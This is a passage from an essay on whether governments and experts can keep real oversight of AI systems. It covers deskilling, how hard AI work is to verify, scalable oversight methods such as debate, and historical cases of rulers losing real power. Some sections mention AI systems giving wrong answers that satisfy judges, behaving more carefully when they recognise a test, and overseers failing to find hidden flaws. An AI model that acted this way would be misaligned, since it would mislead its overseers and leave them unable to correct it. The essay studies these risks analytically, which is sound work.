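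Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the doctors were still using AI on other days. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) provides some evidence against this explanation. A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms didn't decline. However, the doctors could have improved with experience over that time, and the detection rate may be too crude a measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that in well-matched groups of patients, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. A benefits officer could likewise keep catching small errors while missing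 more of the serious ones.

In October 2026 the review *Augmentation or erosion?* still found only one study with direct evidence that AI deskills clinicians, the Polish one. On balance, a few months of AI assistance probably does little lasting damage to an expert's ability to spot abnormalities. But the doctors in that study kept steering the camera and looking at every image, whereas the benefits officer has stopped assessing claims altogether.

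Airline pilots have handed over more of their work, and for longer. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Casner and colleagues of pilots who had trained to fly by hand but spent most of their careers using automation. Their control of the aircraft was rusty but largely intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of its position, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

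The pilots' results count against the hope that judgement will outlast practical skill. Bainbridge worried that operators would lose both manual skill and knowledge, but these pilots kept their manual skills better than their thinking skills. Macnamara and colleagues report the same pattern in research on skill decay generally, with people losing more skill in tasks that demand mental effort than in mainly physical ones. Officials who assess claims or draft budgets do almost entirely mental work, so the pilots' results support the worry of Mitchell and colleagues about overseers better than the colonoscopy studies do.

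### People who never do the work

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well people learn a new skill with AI. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a tool for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, though most had at least four years' programming experience. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

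The quiz tested whether people could find errors, understand what a piece of code does and explain the ideas behind it, which are the skills a person needs to supervise code written by AI. It didn't test code writing. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary, though the difference Shen and Tamkin report, 4.15 points out of 27, is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

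The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. How people used the AI also mattered a great deal:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
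| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write code and explain it | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or able participants may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later. Still, random assignment makes the overall difference more convincing than the Polish before-and-after comparison. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which do more of the work without waiting for a question.

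Two less controlled studies suggest the same thing. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final round, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, and looked for signs in their records that AI was doing their practice for them. Users with stronger signs of this generally improved more slowly.

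The exceptions were users on the rosters of two elite competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these, the university contest ICPC, those who shifted further towards AI-style practice tended to perform better when AI was forbidden. *When the Scaffold Stays On* suggests that qualifying rounds select people who use AI to learn rather than to avoid learning. A welfare office could similarly test recruits without AI before letting them oversee the system. That would help it choose among recruits, but it would still have to train them.

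In medicine, it is still uncertain how training with AI affects beginners' later work without it. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) combined randomised trials in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* and found that trainees detect more adenomas with AI.

### Whether people notice the decline

People who stop doing a task know they are out of practice, but Macnamara and colleagues suggest that people who use an AI assistant may not realize when they are, because they are still doing the task and getting good results. A surgeon whose operations go smoothly may never consider how they would go without the assistant. Learners may also mistake a clear explanation for real understanding, or believe they have considered every possibility when they have considered only the AI's suggestions. This was a hypothesis,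 and in 2024 Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skills.

An overseer who doesn't notice the decline may start to do harm. Suppose the benefits officer used to catch 70% of the AI system's errors and now catches 30%, but feels as confident as ever and still overturns 1% of sound decisions. If the system gets 2% of 10,000 claims wrong, the officer used to correct 140 errors and create 98 new ones. Now the officer corrects only 60 and still creates 98. An officer who knew about the decline could overturn fewer decisions, ask for a second opinion or request training. If managers provide training only when officers ask for it, an officer who hasn't noticed the decline may go without it for years.

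Researchers have since tested parts of the hypothesis. The programming trial supports the claim that AI can hinder learning, but the colonoscopy studies leave the claim about experts unsettled. The evidence on awareness is mixed. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes an experiment with 452 people in which those who used AI got better results but overestimated their scores, even when they could earn a bonus for an accurate estimate. However, they were estimating how well they had done with AI, and might have been more modest about their ability without it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who had worked without AI rated their own learning higher, so the AI users seem to have had some sense that they had learned less.

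People can also make the opposite mistake, as the physicians in the heart-sound experiment did when they lost confidence in their first answers. None of these experiments properly tested Macnamara and colleagues' idea. Such a test would ask experts to predict how they would score without AI, before and after a year of working with it, and compare those predictions with their actual scores.

### How much practice a rarely used skill needs

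Overseers may misjudge their own skill, so setting a minimum amount of practice helps. Regulators do this with a pilot's three landings and a reactor operator's quarterly shifts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires reactor operators to repeat their training at least every two years. They practise the most serious emergencies, such as a loss of coolant, every year, and some other faults every two years.

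Research on skill decay suggests that long gaps between exercises are risky. In a 1998 meta-analysis of 53 articles, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice. After more than a year, the average person did worse than about 92% of people had done at the end of training. A 2012 review found that health workers' skills in advanced life support, which is used in emergencies such as cardiac arrest, faded within six months to a year of a course, and faster than their knowledge. Someone with decades of experience may keep a skill longer than someone fresh from a course, as the pilots kept their control of the aircraft. But if the ministry's economists work out one region's grant by hand every January, they may be badly out of practice by the autumn.

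The quarterly rules for pilots and reactor operators fit this evidence better than an annual exercise would, but the minimum practice they require may not be enough. The three required landings give a pilot little practice at recognising a failed instrument, which was among the skills that had declined most in Casner's study.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular practice with the AI switched off, and measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. A hospital that measured only performance with AI could miss a decline in doctors' own skill for as long as the AI worked. Someone also has to check that people really practise without AI. When Shen and Tamkin first piloted their experiment online, about a third of the group without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about a quarter, so the researchers moved to another platform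 and checked screen recordings.

### Learning to judge without doing the work

All this matters less if judging work is a separate skill from doing it. Editors improve novels they couldn't have written, and a driving examiner can see that a learner has missed a stop sign without having driven recently. If so, an office might train people to assess AI decisions without requiring them to spend years doing the work first.

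There is some evidence that people can learn to judge work without producing it themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, five people who had the AI write code but also asked it to explain the code or answer questions about it scored about 75% on average, higher than the average for people who had worked without AI. MIT News describes a 2026 study by Danry, Rani and colleagues in which people used AI to help them judge news but did not write any. Some of the ways the AI talked to them were associated with better detection later, when they were on their own.

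Reactor rules also treat supervision as a skill that people can practise in its own right. Senior operators get credit for a control exercise if they direct or evaluate it while a colleague works the controls. In Casner's study, pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the mental tasks. This is indirect evidence that pilots who actively follow the automation may keep more of their judgement.

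But the programming trial also suggests a limit. The people who had done the work themselves had their biggest advantage in finding errors, which is much of an overseer's job, and their smallest in reading code, which the AI group had also practised. Perhaps people learn to find errors mainly by making them and having to fix them. If so, an office could give recruits plenty of faulty recommendations to diagnose, and tell them each time whether their diagnosis was right.

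A welfare office could test whether overseers need to have done the work themselves. For three months, a randomly chosen half of its recruits would assess claims by hand, while the other half looked for planted errors and learned the right answers. Both groups would then look for a new kind of error. If the second group did as well as the first, the office could train overseers without preserving the old job. It would still need someone who could work out the right answers for the exercises.

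### Rebuilding a lost capacity

An expert who is out of practice can often recover a skill faster than a beginner can learn it. An institution that has lost all its experts can't rely on this, though it may still be able to rebuild that expertise.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) lost most of its knowledge of how to make a secret material code-named Fogbank, which it needed in the 2000s to refurbish warheads for submarine missiles. The government had last made the material in the 1980s. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the NNSA had few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The NNSA spent about $69 million solving the production problems, and the refurbishment fell about a year behind schedule.

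Better records would not have solved everything. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode, one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and modern cleaning methods removed it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down or taught it to anyone. It helped the engineers greatly that the old warheads still existed, because they could judge the new material against the old.

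A welfare office that had lost its last experienced officers would need teachers, and for some years it could bring people back from retirement. Recruits would also need old claims with reliable answers to practise on, taken from records the AI system had not influenced. If the system had summarised every medical letter and recommended every award for ten years, the recent files would mainly show what was normal for the system. The last decisions people had made independently might follow rules that no longer applied. Training would also take time, and meanwhile the office would have to keep paying claimants, probably with the help of the same AI system.

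Maintaining the capacity would be easier. Suppose each officer decided two of the forty daily claims by hand before seeing the system's recommendation. An officer who can decide 20 claims a day by hand would spend a tenth of their time on this and decide 440 claims in a year of 220 working days. Recruits could decide more of their claims by hand, with experienced officers correcting their decisions, and the office would build up a set of recent decisions that the AI had not influenced. The finance ministry has only one budget a year, but its economists could work out a few regions' grants by hand every quarter.

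## Can people check work they could not do themselves?

Regular practice can keep the welfare office's officers able to check an AI system that does their work, but the finance ministry's economists have to check a formula they could never have written. This evaluation asymmetry weakens their control less when work is much easier to check than to do.

### When checking is easy

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. A clerk looking for them by hand could divide it by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. A clerk who already has the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes, where finding the factors is practically impossible but checking them takes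 a split second.

The clerk doesn't have to know how to factor numbers or trust whoever supplied the answer. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the factors are hard information. If all government work could be checked this way, a minister could safely oversee a system far more capable than the whole ministry.

### The air conditioner

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks such examples are misleading. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that thinking about NP leads people to feel that checking is easier in general, because they have only looked at problems chosen for being easy to check.

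Outside that class, checking can be harder than doing the work. Anyone can write a computer program that stops, such as one that prints the number 1 and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

Wentworth's everyday example is an air conditioner that was the top-rated new model on Amazon. As *Preregistration* describes it, the machine cools the room but also draws hot air from outside into the house. Buyers have all summer to test it, but they feel the cool air and don't think to blame the machine for the heat elsewhere, so the flaw never gets fixed. If ordinary buyers miss a flaw that a heating engineer would spot, experts may also miss flaws in the work of a system that knows more than they do.

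The air conditioner example shows that checking can be hard, but not that it is harder than producing, because a buyer who can't spot the flaw couldn't have designed a better air conditioner either. This distinction doesn't help the minister much. The AI system will write the budget rule anyway, so the minister needs to know whether the ministry's economists can check it at all.

A better reply is that overseers don't have to accept everything they receive. Someone who wants a program that stops can reject any program too obscure to judge and ask for a simpler one. The minister could likewise refuse a formula that the economists can't follow, as Bainbridge's argument suggested. The ministry might lose some good rules, but it would keep control. However, this works only if overseers realise when they have failed to check something, and the buyers of the air conditioner thought they had checked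 it.

### Which government tasks have a cheap check

Governments do some work that is nearly as easy to check as a multiplication, and some that nobody can check in time.

| Task | How someone could check it | Cost and limits of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing up a hospital rota | A simple program confirms that nobody has two shifts at once | Seconds, but it won't show whether staff can bear the rota |
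| Calculating a benefit under fixed rules | A second program recalculates it, or engineers verify the software | A lot of work once and little afterwards |
| Summarising a medical letter | An officer reads the letter | Minutes, which cancels much of the time saved |
| Deciding a disability claim | Two experienced caseworkers decide it independently | About 40 minutes of skilled work, and they may disagree |
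| Forecasting tax revenue | The ministry compares the forecast with the result | A year, and one bad forecast may be bad luck |
| Writing a budget rule that survives a recession | The ministry waits for a recession | Perhaps a decade, and nobody sees what another rule would have done |
| Deciding how much richer regions owe poorer ones | No check exists, because there is no correct answer | Elected politicians have to choose |

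The second row already has a real example. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, researchers in France have used formal verification to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires.

Many proposals combine several of these tasks. The budget rule contains arithmetic, a revenue forecast and a choice about fairness. A clerk can confirm that the regional grants add up to the total, and an economist can compare the system's past forecasts with what happened. A rule that passes both checks could still fail in a recession.

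### A proof of 43 million lines

The best evidence that people can check work beyond their own abilities comes from mathematics. Mathematicians used to check a proof by reading it, but they can now write the theorem, its definitions and every step of the argument in a programming language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used Lean on what may be the longest proof ever written. The theorem concerns groups, which are collections of transformations such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Large finite groups break down into simple groups, much as molecules break down into atoms, and the theorem lists every finite simple group. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous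 Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

The formalization exposed errors that human readers had missed. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing assumptions, but 34 needed more attention. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one major step. They avoided it by taking another route.

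If the kernel works properly, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, however long the proof is and whoever or whatever wrote it. A mathematician can therefore rely on the result after reading only the theorem and the definitions it depends on, rather than all 43.1 million lines. This still takes an expert, but one person can do it.

The kernel can itself have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, an expert in formal verification, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Kumar then found that the same method could make Lean accept a false statement. According to *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, the kernel had skipped a required check, and Lean's developers released a fix on the day they learned of the flaw.

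Such bugs are less worrying because programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that a kernel, unlike the AI models whose proofs it checks, applies fixed rules literally and is unaffected by persuasive writing. These safeguards matter for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026, because it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read.

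### What the checker leaves to people

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people have to judge whether it is the theorem they wanted. In October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists examined the Lean code and said they were satisfied that the formal statement matched the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they "do not claim to fully understand" the model's 1,147-page written proof.

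Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, replied in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's model had proved only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem accepts this form only if the solver also establishes certain properties of the theory. Woit doesn't claim to have found a faulty step, and the kernel can't settle the dispute because it is about what the problem asks for.

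A formal proof can also differ from the explanation published with it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper on another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, with the Lean code released alongside it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the two didn't correspond. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but anyone who studied the paper to learn why the theorem is true would have learned a different argument from the one Lean checked.

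A ministry could make the same kinds of mistake. Suppose it obtains a proof that no region's grant will ever fall. If the formal statement measures grants in cash, and prices rise by 10%, a region whose grant stays the same can buy about 9% less with it. The proof would be correct, but the minister would still have broken the promise. An economist could catch this by reading one definition, without following the proof.

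People also have to decide whether a proved result is useful. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies' race to solve famous problems harms mathematics. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) also calls expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics.

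A minister might care less about understanding than a mathematician does. If someone has proved that a rule keeps the budget balanced under stated conditions, the ministry can benefit from it without knowing why it works. But understanding helps when the conditions change. If a new tax replaces an old one, economists who know why the rule works can see which term to alter. Without that knowledge, they have to ask the AI system for another rule and another proof.

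### How cryptographers judged an AI's discovery

An internal Claude model had found a faster quantum method for solving some problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, and in November 2026 experts had to assess it. The discovery had possible consequences for governments and banks. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break much of the encryption in use today, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen replacements. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattice problems of this kind being hard to solve.

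Anthropic shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers. Two weeks later, when Anthropic published its papers, the panel released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It found that the attack falls far short of breaking the two standards, because attacking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

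The new method is faster in the sense that the number of steps it needs grows more slowly as a lattice problem gets larger. A simplified formula shows how such a method can still be useless. Suppose an attack on a problem of size n takes 2 to the power c(log₂ n)² steps, where c is a constant. If n is 256, log₂ n is 8, so the attack takes 2⁶⁴ steps when c is 1 but 2¹⁰²⁴ when c is 16. A proof that the number of steps follows this formula for some c isn't enough for a bank to know whether it is in danger. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a formally verified proof doesn't necessarily have the security implications that people attribute to it.

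CIRG's members also knew that ML-KEM and ML-DSA become more secure by adding lattice components of a fixed size, 256, whereas the new attack gains its advantage as each component grows. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, so it recommended the highest security level that each application can support and designs that let organisations replace a broken scheme quickly. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

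Cryptographers had learned through years of their own work to estimate the resources an attack on a particular system would need, and to advise organisations how to respond. They had also had some practice in April 2024, when the researcher Yilei Chen claimed to have found a much more powerful quantum attack on lattices. Experts needed eight days to find an error in Chen's paper, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024). CIRG's members used AI models to help optimise Anthropic's attack and estimate the resources it would need, but they could judge what the estimate meant.

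An earlier case shows how much harder checking is without that background. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model developed this attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers who were not experts in cryptography then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They and their colleagues spent several hundred hours learning enough to validate the claim and write it up.

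The other attack was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and was much easier to check because the researchers could run it from start to finish. With another of the model's attacks, they could choose a secret key at random and see whether the attack recovered it. Nobody can run the November attack in the same way, because the quantum computers it requires don't exist. Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* reports that HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the day after Anthropic published the attack on HAWK.

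CIRG's assessment is good evidence that experts can judge a discovery they didn't make. But some of the world's leading cryptographers took two weeks to make an initial assessment of one set of results. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 mathematical manuscripts, according to Mehta. A single panel that spent two weeks on each would need more than 27 years to assess them all.

### Giving the judge help from AI

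Scalable oversight means using AI to help weaker judges supervise stronger systems. The simplest method is task decomposition. An AI system might split the ministry's 200 pages of simulations into 200 claims, each small enough for an economist to check in an hour. The economists could then check every claim in 200 hours of work without understanding the whole model.

But if the economists judge each claim correctly 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they have only a 13% chance of judging all 200 correctly (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The claims may also each be sound but rest on conflicting assumptions. For example, one page might assume that interest rates will fall and another that they will rise. Someone has to check how the pages fit together, and that may be as hard as checking the original model.

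Another method is to use a second AI system as a critic. An economist might need a month to discover that the simulations leave out one region's debts, but only minutes to confirm it once the critic has pointed to the right page. But if the critic finds no flaw, the economist can't tell whether the model is sound or the critic missed something.

In debate, two AI systems try to convince a human judge of opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose one system argues that the budget rule would survive a recession and the other that it wouldn't. They identify which half of the 200 pages contains their main disagreement, then which half of that half, and so on. After eight rounds, less than a page remains in dispute (200 ÷ 2⁸ ≈ 0.8). The minister may then only have to check one assumption about tax revenue against the records from the last recession.

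Debate works well when a disagreement comes down to a single point that the judge can settle. It works less well when the answer depends on weighing hundreds of pages together, or when neither system has detected the flaw.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. Human judges answered 88% correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But these judges lacked only the text, and the debaters could quote from it. The minister has all 200 pages but can't understand them, a problem that is harder to solve by quoting the text.

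In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system. They had AI models of different abilities play games in which one oversees another, and rated the models on a scale like the one for chess players, where a player rated 400 points higher can expect a score of about 91%. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the overseer, with models of intermediate strength helping where useful. The estimate was about 52% for debate, but only 9% to 14% for three other games, including one that involved finding hidden flaws in computer code. Success fell further against still stronger systems.

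These estimates come from simple games and older models, so the percentages may not apply to a ministry. The differences between the games are more informative, because they suggest that a method which works in a debate may fail when the overseer has to find something the other side has hidden. AI systems can also learn to give wrong answers that satisfy a judge.

### When overseers can't tell how large the gap is

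A ministry that wants to rely on any of these methods needs to know roughly how far ahead of it the AI system is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that AI capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. On its mostly software tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models have reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

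If that pace continued for a year, 27 hours would become about 270. Redoing a task to check the answer would then take nearly seven working weeks. Researchers who design such tests also have to find harder tasks whose answers they can still check. The ministry would have to guess how well the results apply to budget rules, where no answer key exists.

Another difficulty, raised in Anthropic's prospectus, is that models may recognise tests. A system that is more careful when it recognises a test will seem more reliable than it is in ordinary use. The ministry might ask its system to write a budget for 2008 and compare the result with what happened, but the system could recognise the year and already know that a recession followed. Invented regions and figures would make the test harder to recognise, and so would mixing test cases into ordinary work, as the welfare office's auditor does.

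Overseers who rely on AI advice should also be wary of trusting it just because it sounds convincing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuading someone to donate is different from convincing an economist that a false forecast is true, and a persuasive adviser may well be right. But if AI can argue this well, a minister's confidence after talking to it is weak evidence that its advice is good. A written forecast that the ministry can later check against the result is much better evidence.

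### Trusting one AI to check another

A ministry that can't check its budget system might buy a second system to do it. It would then need a reason to trust the second system, and a third would raise the same question. Longer chains don't solve the problem. If each of five systems checks the next, slightly stronger one, and each check independently has a 95% chance of working, the chance that all five checks work is about 77%.

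The chain of checks can stop at one that people have reason to trust without relying on another AI. Lean's kernel is one example, because it is small, follows fixed rules and has independent implementations. Running an attack on a cipher is another, because anyone can see whether it recovers the key. These checks give people good reason to accept an answer even from a system nobody trusts.

For other work, the ministry could rely on a checker's measured record. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the automated classifier did far better than the human testers, and people could see this without understanding how it made its decisions. But such a test covers only errors that someone knew how to plant.

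Experts are another possible stopping point, as they were for CIRG. They can use AI to search for flaws or estimate costs and still judge the results, if they know enough themselves to notice when the AI's answer makes no sense. A ministry that replaced its economists with AI checkers would lose this stopping point, even if the checkers were better at finding most errors.

The minister could use all of these methods for different parts of the budget rule. Software can prove that the grants add up and that no region loses more than a set amount in real terms. An independent statistics office can record how accurate the forecasts have been, and economists can check that the definitions mean what the minister intends. None of these methods can establish how the rule would perform in a recession unlike any before. To reduce this risk, the ministry could ask for a simpler rule that its economists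 understand, or limit how much money the original rule controls until it has been through a downturn.

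## Can a state keep real power over systems it does not understand?

Rulers had the finance minister's problem long before AI. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber compared the politician in charge of a modern administration to a dilettante facing experts. Trained officials know the files and precedents, and the person giving them orders usually doesn't. Weber thought this was true of any ruler, including an elected parliament.

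Weber thought absolute monarchs had especially little control over their officials. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and by Weber's account his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. An absolute monarch had to rely on officials to learn what the administration was doing, while a constitutional king could also learn it from public criticism. Officials also protected their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, so Weber wanted parliaments to have the power to investigate them.

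Developers of AI systems understand their own work much less well than Weber's officials understood theirs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted in the British magazine Prospect, 2026). A minister who asks for an explanation may therefore find that even the supplier can't give one.

### How legislatures make up for knowing less

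Political scientists disagree about how much power politicians lose when they delegate to experts. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One assumes that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. The other assumes that oversight is enough to prevent this.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) makes the best-known argument for the more hopeful view. In a "police patrol", Congress itself inspects a sample of an agency's work for violations. In a "fire alarm", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions, challenge them and seek a remedy, then waits for complaints. The paper argues that members of Congress sensibly prefer fire alarms, because patrols use up time on conduct that bothers no voter, while complainants do much of the work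 of a fire alarm at their own expense. It also argues that scholars who thought Congress neglected oversight had looked only for patrols.

Fire-alarm oversight requires little technical knowledge. A claimant whose benefit stops can tell a legislator about it without understanding the formula. But someone has to respond, and Hall and Miler (2008) point out that good procedures reduce but do not remove the need for legislators to step in. According to MacDonald and McGrath (2016), committees often respond because it makes them look good to interest groups and constituents, which is little help to people with no group behind them.

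The response can also be slow. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) describes a congressional investigation into a Facebook group linked to misconduct at the US border agency. The agency had known of the misconduct for years before the public learned of the group. Congress and the administration then fought over access to information, and the investigation took several more years.

Legislatures also use rival agencies, auditors and annual budgets, and they benefit from leaks. All these checks developed around human officials, and AI systems would change them in different ways.

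| Tool | Why it works on human officials | What changes if the officials are AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | People know when an agency has harmed them | Plain harms still come to light, but AI can also write complaints in bulk |
| Rival agencies | Agencies compete for money and influence, so they expose each other's mistakes | Agencies that use the same system may share its mistakes |
| Audits | Auditors read files and question staff | Auditors can repeat a case as often as they like, though the system may recognise a test |
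| Budgets | Officials want staff, pay and promotion | A cut hurts the supplier and the public, but may not change how the system behaves |
| Leaks | Officials who object can go to the press | Fewer people see what happens inside the agency |

Auditing could improve the most. An auditor could submit the same disability claim a thousand times, changing only the claimant's postcode, and see whether the award changed. Staff in a human office would notice such a test. The auditor doesn't need expertise in disability law to know that a postcode shouldn't matter, but would need it to judge whether the award was right.

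Complaints are harder to assess. In a later book, *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and McCubbins argue that people can learn from a stranger with unknown motives if, for example, the stranger faces a penalty for lying or has visibly made an effort. A fifty-page complaint was once evidence that someone cared enough to write it. If an AI assistant can produce one in a minute, legislators lose that evidence and may need another AI system to sort their post.

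A legislature could also leave the decisions to experts. Prospect recalls that the political scientist Robert Dahl considered this for nuclear weapons in 1985 and rejected it, because experts have no special skill in moral judgement and may not be benevolent. But Dahl admitted that the public had already handed these decisions to a small group, and would have to recover "a control that in fact we have never had". Democracies have lived for decades with formal control over weapons that few of their legislators understood. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, which is encouraging but may owe more to luck or deterrence than to oversight.

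### Monarchs who kept only the title

In the exchange with Tom Davidson about whether leaders would keep control of their AI advisers, Jan Kulveit used the British monarchy to show that a ruler can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name. It descends from customs officials of the thirteenth century, when the monarch had a large say in customs and could spend the money.

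Another commenter replied that kings lost power through violence or the threat of it, not gradually and unnoticed. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was beheaded after a civil war, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI was executed in France. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what might happen if they didn't. The equivalent for AI would then be a violent takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender in the rest.

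The history gives each of them some support. Revolt ended the kings' attempts to govern without Parliament, but the royal veto fell out of use without one. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse a bill, in 1708, and no law has abolished the power since. By then force had settled that Parliament would win a confrontation, and the Crown depended on it for money. Starting another confrontation would have been pointless, because a monarch who kept refusing Parliament's bills would have had trouble paying the army.

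The comparison shows that a right can survive for three centuries after its holder has lost the ability to use it. It is poor evidence that rulers would lose power without noticing, since the Stuart kings noticed and fought. It also reveals little about competence. Charles I understood Parliament's demands well and lost because its army was stronger.

The Merovingian kings of the Franks are a closer match, because they lost power to their own administrators. The mayors of the palace began as managers of the royal household. By the late seventh century they led the army and controlled much of the land and many of the offices that kings had once given out. Einhard, Charlemagne's biographer, writes that the last Merovingians sat on the throne and gave ambassadors answers that others had taught them. In 751 the mayor Pepin took the crown with the pope's approval.

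Einhard served Pepin's descendants and had reason to make the old kings look useless. The mayors also fought battles to gain power, though mostly against rival nobles and one another. Still, they governed for decades behind kings who kept the title, and several of those kings came to the throne as children, too young to judge what their mayors did. Such a king could hardly rebel, because the people who would have carried out his orders worked for the mayor. A ministry can end up in a similar position even if its AI system has none of the mayors' ambition, as long as every order and every report passes through that system.

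### A veto that needs proof

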